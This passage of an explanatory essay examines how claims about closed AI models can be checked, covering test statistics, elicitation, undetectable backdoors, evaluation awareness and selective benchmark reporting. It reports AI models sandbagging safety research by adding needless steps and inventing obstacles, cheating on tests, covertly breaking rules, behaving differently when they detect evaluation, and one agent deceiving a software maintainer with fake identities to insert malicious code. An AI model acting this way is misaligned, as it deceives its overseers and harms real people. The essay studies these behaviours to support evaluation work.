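All this assumes independent trials, and trials that reuse the same prompts are not fully independent. If 1% of prompts always trigger a failure and the rest never do, a tester who picks 100 prompts at random and runs each one 100 times has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of picking no bad prompts and getting 10,000 clean trials. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.03% if applied to the 10,000 trials, far below the true rate of 1%, and a correct bound of 3% if applied to the 100 prompts.

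Anthropic's main automated audit of Opus 4.6 consisted of about 2,400 conversations, using each of about 770 instructions three times. If a type of failure never appeared, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1 in 800 if each conversation is counted separately, or about 1 in 260 if each instruction is counted once. The second figure is safer because nobody knows in advance how much a failure depends on the instruction.

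More seriously, the bound applies only to the kind of prompts in the test, however many there are. Test prompts tend to be shorter, cleaner and more obviously about the thing being tested than users' prompts, and testers often write them to provoke failures. The failure rate in the test could therefore be higher or lower than in real use. In Anthropic's audits, Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for help making controlled drugs, but it occasionally complied when the request used molecular formulas or took the form of an advanced exam question. In a small pilot in which the model operated a computer with ordinary office programs, it put detailed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. A tester who asked only direct questions in a chat window would have missed these failures and calculated a misleadingly low bound.

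Outsiders can reduce this error by using real conversations from WildChat, as Williams and colleagues showed, but only the developer knows what people are currently asking the model. Even so, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that rare failures may take the company prolonged observation to detect, that comparisons become difficult when users and tasks change, and that its monitors may miss misbehavior.

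Outsiders can miss failures too, since they also need a way to recognize them, and with thousands of trials they usually rely on another AI model. If this grader catches only half of the failures and flags none in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 6/n instead of 3/n. UK AISI accounted for missed cases when it used an automated monitor to count attempts by models to cheat in its evaluations. It estimated how often the monitor missed examples that people had identified, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the counts as lower bounds.

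### What a model can do

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, and to disprove a claim that no model can. In December 2026 UK AISI described a test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious defenses and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

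A success still has to be genuine, and people can overstate what it proves. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that made Zero Energy easier to attack than a real company. The network had no human defenders, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. UK AISI had also switched off the models' own safeguards. The result therefore proves that the models could break into that network under those conditions, but how far that ability extends to other networks is a matter of judgment.

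Models also cheat on tests. When Anthropic improved its method of detecting cheating, it found 11 more problems in a web research test that a team of Opus 4.6 agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran the problems, and the model solved 8 of the 11 properly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Only someone with the transcripts could have found out that the cheating had so little effect on the score.

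Failures are much harder to interpret than successes. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean bringing out what a model can do. A failed test gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, and that bound depends on how good the elicitation was. A better tester can raise the bound, and nobody can be sure that it has reached the model's full ability.

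The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes UK AISI's advice to read even the Zero Energy findings, which are among its most impressive, as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human to steer it could all improve the result. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and cost $168. In the tests it used earlier in 2026 to track progress in hacking, UK AISI allowed models only 2.5 million tokens per task, and it acknowledged that this understated what recent models could do. Under the same limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would very probably have failed Zero Energy, mainly because of the limit rather than a lack of ability.

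A model may also do less than it can. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra worked badly on safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist. So they gave it matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the results. Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden checklist when the stated purpose was improving AI capabilities, and about 10% when it was safety. One of the researchers said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suspected that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly. Whatever the reason, an outsider who ran only the safety version would have underestimated the model by more than a third.

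The public version of a model may also refuse dangerous tasks or have filters that block them. If a customer asks for help with a pathogen and gets nothing useful, the model may lack the knowledge, or the safeguards may have blocked the answer. Evaluators who need to know which it is ask the developer for a version without the safeguards, and the developer decides whether to provide it.

Many of the claims that matter most for safety are about what a model cannot do. An outsider can refute "this model cannot help a novice make a weapon", but the best support any tester can give for it is something like "skilled people with this budget, these tools and this version of the model tried for two weeks and failed". Such evidence is useful, especially when the testers had a reason to want to succeed, but it goes out of date when someone invents a better way to elicit the model's capabilities.

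### Hidden behavior

A claim about how a model would behave in untested conditions is a prediction. The prediction is usually reasonable, because models that behave well on many varied inputs tend to behave well on similar ones. But a model could have a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes its behavior when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a string of 20 random letters, there are about 2 × 10^28 possible strings, and a tester who tries them at random has no realistic chance of finding the trigger.

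*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases a tester gains nothing by replacing random search with a cleverer strategy, such as looking for patterns in the model's answers that suggest where a trigger is. The paper considered classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. For example, a bank might hire an outside company to train a classifier, and the company might secretly keep a "backdoor key". With the key, the company can alter any application very slightly so that the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants.

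"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows, as its main result for black-box testing, that a dishonest trainer can backdoor any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. This holds even if the tester can query both versions side by side. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography that much of online security already relies on. It also assumes that the tester has realistic computing power, since a tester with unlimited time could try every input.

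For certain simple training methods, a developer can plant a backdoor that a tester provably cannot detect even with the complete model and its training data, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Even white-box access would therefore not always be enough to detect a backdoor.

The bank can still measure the classifier's accuracy by testing it on applications whose correct answers it knows. The backdoor does not affect this measurement, because altered applications that trigger it almost never occur by chance. For the same reason, the bank cannot learn from this test whether the company that trained the classifier can manipulate it.

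The theorem is about classifiers, and its result for white-box testing covers only training methods far simpler than those used for modern language models. It shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that anyone has planted one in a commercial model, and many cruder backdoors are detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think that a trainer who plants a backdoor by tampering with the training data would probably leave traces that a white-box tester could find. They also discuss defenses that do not involve detection, such as proof that the trainer followed an agreed procedure, or adding random noise to each input, but each has weaknesses.

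For claims about closed models, the theorem's main consequence is that no amount of black-box testing can certify that an arbitrary model from an untrusted developer has no hidden trigger. Confidence that a particular model has none has to come partly from evidence about its developers and how they trained it.

### When the model knows it is being tested

A model may behave differently under test because it detects the test, even if nobody planted that behavior. In January 2026 Anthropic gave Apollo Research access to an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, and to another two days later. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs very often included remarks that it seemed to be in an evaluation. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments that would have taken a long time to develop,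 and it declined to give a formal assessment. According to a summary that Apollo helped write for the system card, the testing is not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

If Apollo had published "no egregious misalignment found" with a caveat, many readers would have remembered only the finding. Refusing was arguably more honest, though it left the public without an assessment. Apollo has not made refusal a general rule. *A Science of Scheming* lists its assessments of several later models, including Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026, which had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed up to then.

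UK AISI also tested Opus 4.6, over three working days, and looked at whether it would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. This looks like good news until one reads the next result. When the institute showed the models two conversations and asked which was a test, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 72% of the time. When they saw one test conversation on its own, Opus 4.6 recognized it 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. The newer model was better at recognizing tests and less likely to mention it, so a tester who relied on its remarks would have drawn the wrong conclusion. (Apollo, using different tests, had seen such remarks often, so the rate also depends heavily on the test.)

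Recognizing a test sometimes changes a model's behavior. Apollo and OpenAI measured this effect by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and observing what it did next. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, in 13.2% of cases. The rate rose to 24.2% when the experimenters removed the passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer cannot run this experiment because it requires editing the model's reasoning partway through.

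Another experiment found the opposite effect. OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and that they mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

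This is probably because the models often misunderstood the test's purpose. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. It succeeded only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which would be a reason to ignore the warnings. The models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, though the tests only approximately matched real cases and there were only six models. If this holds more widely, outsiders can trust claims that one model behaves better than another more than claims about how often either misbehaves.

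These results make it hard to correct for evaluation awareness, because the direction of its effect varies from test to test. If models always behaved better in tests, a tester could at least treat the measured rate of misbehavior as a minimum. Instead, the tester needs to know how awareness affects the particular model in the particular test, and usually can't find this out with black-box access.

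AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that finding, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

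A model that raises the possibility of a test may well behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% of trials in which this happens can still be useful evidence. But the tester has few other trials to compare them with. If 1,000 trials show no misbehavior, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the misbehavior rate. If the tester trusts only the roughly 40 trials in which the model never raised the possibility, the bound rises to 7.5%. Even those 40 may include some in which the model recognized the test without mentioning it.

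The developer can examine a model more closely than outsiders can, but it may not report everything that readers need. When Anthropic examined the internal signals of Mythos 5.2 during its audits, it found that the model's awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little information about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems fair, because without that information readers do not know whether to adjust the model's safety results up or down. Methods that suppress a model's awareness of tests from the inside can help answer the question, but they require deeper access.

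### How a model works and how its makers trained it

Two models can give the same outputs for different reasons, and outsiders cannot tell them apart through black-box testing. When Claude Fable 5.2 refuses a question about a virus, the refusal might come from the model's training or from a separate filter Anthropic placed around it. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because they could then run the model without the filter. A customer might find hints, such as refusals that arrive unusually quickly or always have the same wording, but these are easy to explain in other ways.

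A model's answers about itself are not conclusive, because they are often false, and even its chain of thought can omit important information. OpenAI's researchers examined GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in sessions where it did poor work on safety research, and in most of them found no obvious decision to underperform. A customer who sees only a summary of the reasoning is unlikely to find an explanation that the developer's staff could not find in the full version.

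Outsiders can check claims about training a little more easily, because training data affects what a model can output. If a model can recite long passages of an obscure novel, the text, or many quotations from it, was almost certainly in the training data. If it cannot, the novel may have been there anyway. So an outsider can sometimes refute "we did not train on this book" but cannot confirm it. Gao and colleagues also found that related models, such as successive Llama models, tend to produce similar outputs. Such similarity may help to show that one company has secretly built on another's model.

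Outsiders sometimes have their own evidence about how a model was trained. Anthropic says that the web crawler it uses to collect training data follows site owners' instructions about what it may copy and is easy to identify when it visits. Website owners can check this in their own records without any access to Claude. If thousands of them checked and found no violations, the claim would be close to a public fact. Anthropic also says that it trains on conversations only from users who have opted in. Users know what they chose but have no records showing what happened to their conversations afterwards, so this claim is at best attested.

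### Refuting a claim with one failure

People who defend outside testing point out that an outsider can often refute a claim that a model is safe with a single reproducible failure, even though they may not be able to confirm that the model is safe. Anyone can report such a failure, and others can verify it by running the same prompt, without having to trust the tester.

Many safety claims have failed this way. In December 2025 the British government summarized two years of UK AISI's testing in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some method of bypassing its safeguards, which would count heavily against a developer's claim that its safeguards were unbreakable. The report does support the more modest claim that safeguards have become harder to bypass. The time the institute's experts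 needed to find a general method of bypassing a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold improvement.

A failure in a test can still be evidence against a model even if the developer argues that the model knew it was being tested and did not take the test seriously, because a model can harm real people during a test. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and gave them access to the real internet. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports that in 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 harmful actions against real people or organizations outside the exercise, and that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In one run, an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code,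 and a human reviewer caught it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning says that the situation is not real. This seems right, since the model sometimes acted on that belief when it was false. But the incident does not refute every claim a developer might make about the product it sells, because UK AISI had disabled safeguards that customers would normally encounter.

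The reply has a more important limit, because careful developers say "rarely" and not "never". When a developer claims a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 and a critic produces one failure, whether it counts against the claim depends on how the critic found it. If it turned up in the first 100 prompts of a random sample of ordinary use, the claim is doubtful, because a failure would appear that early less than 1% of the time if the claim were true. If the critic spent a week searching for it, the claim may still be accurate, because such a search shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. OpenAI uses AI agents to search its own models for failures in this way, and the agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records.

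A refutation of a claim about a closed model can also stop being reproducible. If the developer updates the model after reading the critic's report, the prompt may no longer work, and the company can say it has solved the problem even if it has blocked only that prompt. Critics should therefore record the exact prompt, settings, version name and date, and have someone else reproduce the failure before they tell the developer about it.

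## How privileged access affects the developer's own results

Most limits on outside testing do not apply to the developer, so its results are often the best available evidence about a closed model. But a developer that can test more versions in more ways also gets more results, and it usually decides which to publish. Some published results will make a model look better than it is, even if everyone involved is honest.

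Privileged access can affect the developer's own results because the developer picks the best of several results, knows the test in advance, or chooses the test setup, or because nobody else has the resources to repeat the experiment.

### Picking the best result

Suppose a developer trains ten equally good variants of a model, gives them all the same test, and publishes only the highest score. Each variant's score is its true score plus some luck, and the standard error measures how large the luck typically is. Since all ten have the same true score, the top variant's lead is entirely luck.

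To work out how large the lead will be, suppose that the luck follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and is independent for each variant. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one variant scores less than x standard errors above its true score. The chance that all ten do so is Φ(x)^10. When x is 1.5, Φ(x) is 0.933, and 0.933^10 is almost exactly 0.5. So there is an even chance that the best score is at least 1.5 standard errors too high. The average is slightly higher. If φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, the average excess for the best of N scores, in standard errors, is

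excess = ∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N − 1) dx

with the integral taken over all values of x. For ten variants this comes to 1.54. It grows slowly as the number of variants rises, from 0.56 for two to 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

In a safety test, the best score is usually the lowest failure rate. If ten checkpoints each misbehave in 1% of cases, and the developer tries each on 1,000 prompts, the best checkpoint will misbehave about 5.5 times on average instead of 10. A developer that releases this checkpoint and reports its result has nearly halved the apparent failure rate without doing anything an engineer would find odd. (Anthropic's policy of reporting the highest-scoring snapshot of Opus 4.6 in tests of dangerous abilities uses the same bias in the cautious direction.)

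The best-documented case concerns LMArena, the leaderboard on which Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 came second. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) draws on records of about 2 million head-to-head votes from the site, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some developers tested many unreleased variants there under aliases and did not have to publish the scores of those they dropped. From January to March 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from any academic laboratory.

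Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They used this position to run an experiment, submitting the same small model twice without telling LMArena. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

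In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes the better of two scores benefits from such random variation.

The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer could gain. In their summary, Singh and colleagues report that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points in simulation. In their main text, they give about 50 points for 20 variants, which is hard to reconcile with the summary. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the scores would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the leaderboard's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes, and one with an 11-point lead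 wins about 52%.

The formula above gives a rough check on these numbers. An excess of 11 points for the best of 50 implies a standard error of about 5 points. The two identical copies had margins of error of around 20 points, which suggests a standard error of about 10. With a standard error of 5 to 10 points, the best of ten equally good variants would score roughly 8 to 16 points too high. That is enough to overtake a few rivals, but it is much less than 100 points.

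A gain of 100 points would require variants that really differ, so choosing the best one would be partly an improvement in the model itself. LMArena makes this argument too, saying that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. The argument holds if the developer releases the winning variant and the developer's users want the same things as LMArena's voters.

LMArena also denied favoring large companies. It said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants when it had capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025 alone.

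Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many each developer could test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena planned a milder rule. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes. New votes reduce the effect of luck on the score because they played no part in the choice of variant. But if old and new votes count equally, an 11-point excess from 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points after 2,000 more. Readers would also not learn how many variants the developer had rejected.

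### Knowing the test in advance

Testing private variants on LMArena also gave developers data, because a developer can see the prompts that users send to its models. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of LMArena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To measure how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a related test, when the mixture had no LMArena data, and 49.9% when LMArena data made up 70% of it.

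LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen on the real leaderboard. That seems right. But the model gained little on other kinds of tasks, which suggests that it had mostly learned what this sort of test rewards.

A better-known dispute concerned FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original and very difficult mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, when leading models could solve fewer than 2% of them. In December OpenAI said its then-unreleased o3 model had solved more than 25%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the project.

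Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known this. In January 2025 a contractor complained publicly, and Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to a large part of the collection with its solutions. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train on the problems. It also said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that it should have pushed harder to tell contributors. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, personally thought OpenAI's score was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

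A developer that keeps a promise not to train on a test can still use the test to choose the checkpoint that scores best, adjust the prompts and tools, or find the topics where the model fails and collect more training data on them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did any of this with FrontierMath, but outsiders had no way to rule it out.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%. Luck is a poor explanation for so large a gap, because with a few hundred problems the standard error of the difference is less than 4 percentage points. But the two runs differed in several ways:

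- The model was not the same. OpenAI had changed o3 between December and April, and one of its staff said that the released version was more optimized for speed and real-world use.
- Epoch thought that OpenAI might have used more computing time or better software around the model.
- Epoch used a newer set of 290 problems, and thought OpenAI's score might come from an older set of 180.

OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, roughly in line with Epoch's result, so the gap was not evidence that OpenAI had misused the problems. But a reader who took "o3 scores 25%" as a description of the product would have been badly wrong, and nobody outside OpenAI could say how much each difference had contributed to the gap.

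FrontierMath no longer distinguishes well between the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, a set of even harder problems that Epoch added in 2025. But the dispute led to new rules. Epoch promised to tell contributors more clearly from the start who was paying and who would see their work. It withheld the solutions to about 50 of the original problems from OpenAI, and it withheld 20 of the 50 Tier 4 problems entirely.

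ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models on puzzles, has a stricter policy. It accepts money from AI developers, but it names its donors and gives them no access to its hidden tasks. Staff and board members with an interest in a developer must stay out of decisions about testing that developer's models.

Hidden tasks are difficult to keep hidden, though, because anyone who tests a closed model has to send the tasks to the developer's servers. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain the tasks it uses for closed models, but it still calls them "semi-private" because some could leak over time. It uses another set, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as theoretically free from leakage, for a competition in which entrants hand over their software and the organizers run it. Developers of leading closed models don't have to agree to hand over theirs.

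A developer can also learn a lot from the type of task even if it never sees the tasks. ARC-AGI-3, one of ARC Prize's tests, puts a model into simple puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, up from the previous record of 7.8%, and ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. The article compares the result with Witness, a private collection of similar games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less and roughly tied with two other models. Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

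Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though it cannot show what Anthropic did. ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure how well a model deals with something new, and a high score is weaker evidence of that if the model has practiced on similar games. Such practice would still be a legitimate way to get better at puzzles.

### Choosing the test setup

Later results on the same test showed how much a model's score can depend on the software around it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 70.3% in another. Both scores can be correct because they measure different things.

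In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explains the difference between the setups, using results from an earlier model in the same series. The standard setup gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second setup, the "provider adapter", uses memory features that the developer has built for its own model. For GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the history of a long game instead of cutting it off. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. (These are not percentages of games solved. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who played the same games.)

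OpenAI had argued for such a setup in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports, from a staff review of the model's attempts, that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it produced about a sixth as much output.

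A developer can run a better test than an outsider because it knows how it trained the model. OpenAI, for example, knew that it had trained Sol to work with access to its earlier reasoning. A tester with a generic setup might have concluded that Sol was bad at learning, when much of the problem was that the software kept erasing what Sol had learned.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize said that a standard approach without any developer's special settings keeps comparisons fair. It also believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under standard conditions. After GPT-6 Astra, it decided to report results both with and without developers' special settings, and to label them.

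So the 70.3% is evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra compares with other models when they all get the same plain interface, and the 100% of what it can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. A company deciding whether to use OpenAI's product should probably care more about the 100%. Someone who wants to know which developer has the better model gets different answers from the two setups. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%, according to Faisal, but on ARC Prize's *Results* page it has 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2's 100%.

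That list is easy to misread because it omits the setup behind each score. It puts GPT-5.6's 7.78%, from the standard setup, in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%, from the adapter. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement but much smaller than the list suggests.

The headline scores for GPT-6 Astra are also the best of several. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort in each setup. In the standard setup, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the three highest levels of effort gave the three highest scores, so most of the variation is probably real. With the adapter, all six scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the best came from the third-highest level. Luck may explain much of the order of the adapter scores, because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average. But ARC Prize published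 all twelve scores, so readers can see how little the choice mattered.

Outsiders can check some of this, because ARC Prize publishes its testing software and replays of the games, and a customer could run the same setup on the public games. OpenAI does not let even ARC Prize read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so the public can see the model's moves but has to rely on OpenAI for much of the explanation.

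### Experiments that only the developer can run

ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $358,500 at retail prices, and each run exceeded the $10,000 limit in its testing policy. ARC Prize may accept free computing credits from developers, which it discloses, but few other outside testers could afford these runs. Outside testers also can't run some experiments because they lack the specialized staff and software needed to train very large models.

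Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. It first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. It then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking exercises. Both did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk.

The result is reassuring only if OpenAI tried hard to bring out gpt-oss's dangerous capabilities. Developers want a high score on most tests, but here a weak effort would have produced the more convenient answer. Bad training data or a training run that ended too early would have made gpt-oss look safer, and nobody outside OpenAI could easily have shown that this had happened.

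OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method, but they did not repeat the experiment. According to the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI gave them a draft of its paper and unpublished details of the training data and methods, and its researchers answered questions for an hour. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones.

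Some changes affected the experiment. OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures and created a new test of that skill, using questions that had not leaked into training data. It also replaced an outdated virology test and tried stronger software around the model. Other changes clarified the paper, such as its assumptions about attackers with few resources. OpenAI rejected a proposal to let the model make several attempts on every test and keep the best one, because its partial experiments suggested this would make little difference.

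The review was worth doing because a missing test or thin training data could have hidden a real danger. But like any review of methods, it would probably have missed a software bug in the training that OpenAI hadn't noticed. The reviewers also had to accept OpenAI's word that the rejected proposal would have made little difference.

OpenAI's claim became easier to check once the company released the weights in August 2025, because anyone with enough computing power could then try to do better. A single success would have refuted the claim. If OpenAI had run the same experiment on a closed model, the review would have remained the only outside check.

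### What registration and hidden tests would remove

Medical researchers try to limit selective reporting by registering a trial before it begins. An AI developer could do the same by stating in advance which version of a model it will test, on which tasks, with what setup and how many times, and by committing to publish the result whatever it is.

In principle, registration removes the bias from picking the best result. A developer that wants to test ten variants and release the winner can register that plan and then report the winner's score on new questions. Any luck that raised the winner's first score will not carry over to the second. But a developer can also run a test privately on its own computers and register it afterward. This is harder to do with a drug trial, which requires patients and hospitals. Registration of AI tests is therefore much more convincing if someone else controls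 the test and can count the attempts, as LMArena can.

A held-out test set, which the developer cannot see beforehand, prevents the developer from training on the answers or adjusting the model to particular questions. When ARC Prize verifies open-source entries, it also compares their scores on hidden and public tasks. For its older ARC-AGI-2 test, it accepts a new score only if the two scores are within 3 percentage points of each other. But hidden tasks offer much less protection against practice on the same type of task, and they become less secret every time someone sends them to a developer's servers.

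Held-out tests do not stop a developer from testing several variants and reporting only the best result. LMArena's users ask new questions every day, so no developer could have memorized them all, but a developer's best-scoring variant still benefited from luck. To prevent this, someone has to limit the number of attempts or publish the results of all of them.

Neither measure determines which setup to use. Registration would stop a developer from choosing among setups after seeing their scores, and it would have made the two o3 results easier to compare. But even if OpenAI had registered the ARC-AGI-3 adapter in advance, its 100% would still have measured something different from the standard score. Reporting both scores with clear labels helps readers more.

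For experiments like the one on gpt-oss, registration could at least record in advance how much effort the developer promises to make, and hidden questions could make the final measurements more reliable. Neither would let outsiders find out whether a better-trained version would have been more dangerous. They would have to train the model themselves to learn this, which requires access to its weights (or a way to fine-tune it on the developer's computers) and enough computing power for a serious attempt.

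## What equal access for verifiers means

OpenAI's staff could repeat the gpt-oss experiment on one of the company's closed models, but outsiders could not. One remedy is to give outside verifiers "equal access", but the phrase can mean at least three things:

- **Staff-level access:** the verifier can see and do what the developer's own researchers can.
- **Sufficient access:** the verifier can see and do enough to test the claim in question.
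- **Equal treatment:** equally competent and trustworthy verifiers get the same access as one another.

A developer could treat all verifiers equally by refusing them all access. How much access a verifier needs depends on the claim it is testing. One claim might require only a tiny part of what the developer's staff can see, while another may require more than even the staff have.

### Three claims that need different access

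Suppose a developer claims that its model recommends equally qualified job applicants at the same rate whether they have typically male or typically female names. A verifier can send the model CVs that differ only in the name and count how often it recommends an interview. This takes black-box access and a lot of queries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d between the two groups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the verifier needs about this many independent replies per group:

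n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the overall rate of recommendation. If p is 50% and the verifier wants to detect a difference of one percentage point, n is 39,200, which means about 78,000 replies in total. An account limited to 1,000 requests a day would need 11 weeks to run the test.

Output probabilities could make it much cheaper. If the model answers with a plain yes or no, the verifier can read the probability of "yes" for each CV and compare the two versions directly. Suppose that the effect of the name averages one point and varies between CVs with a standard deviation of five points. About 200 pairs of CVs would then be enough. (The saving is smaller for a model that reasons before it answers, because the probability depends on the reasoning it happens to write.)

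*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) matches testing techniques to the access they require. With gradients, for example, a verifier can estimate which parts of an input most influenced the model's answer. This might help explain a bias, but a verifier can detect the bias without gradients.

A claim that the model has no hidden goal is much harder to test, and nobody knows what access would be sufficient. A verifier would probably want the model's internals, its checkpoints, the training records and months to study them. The developer's staff have all of this and may still be unable to settle the question. Tlaie and Farrell point out that developers have limited insight into how their own models work internally. Staff-level access would give a verifier the best evidence available, but that evidence would not prove the claim.

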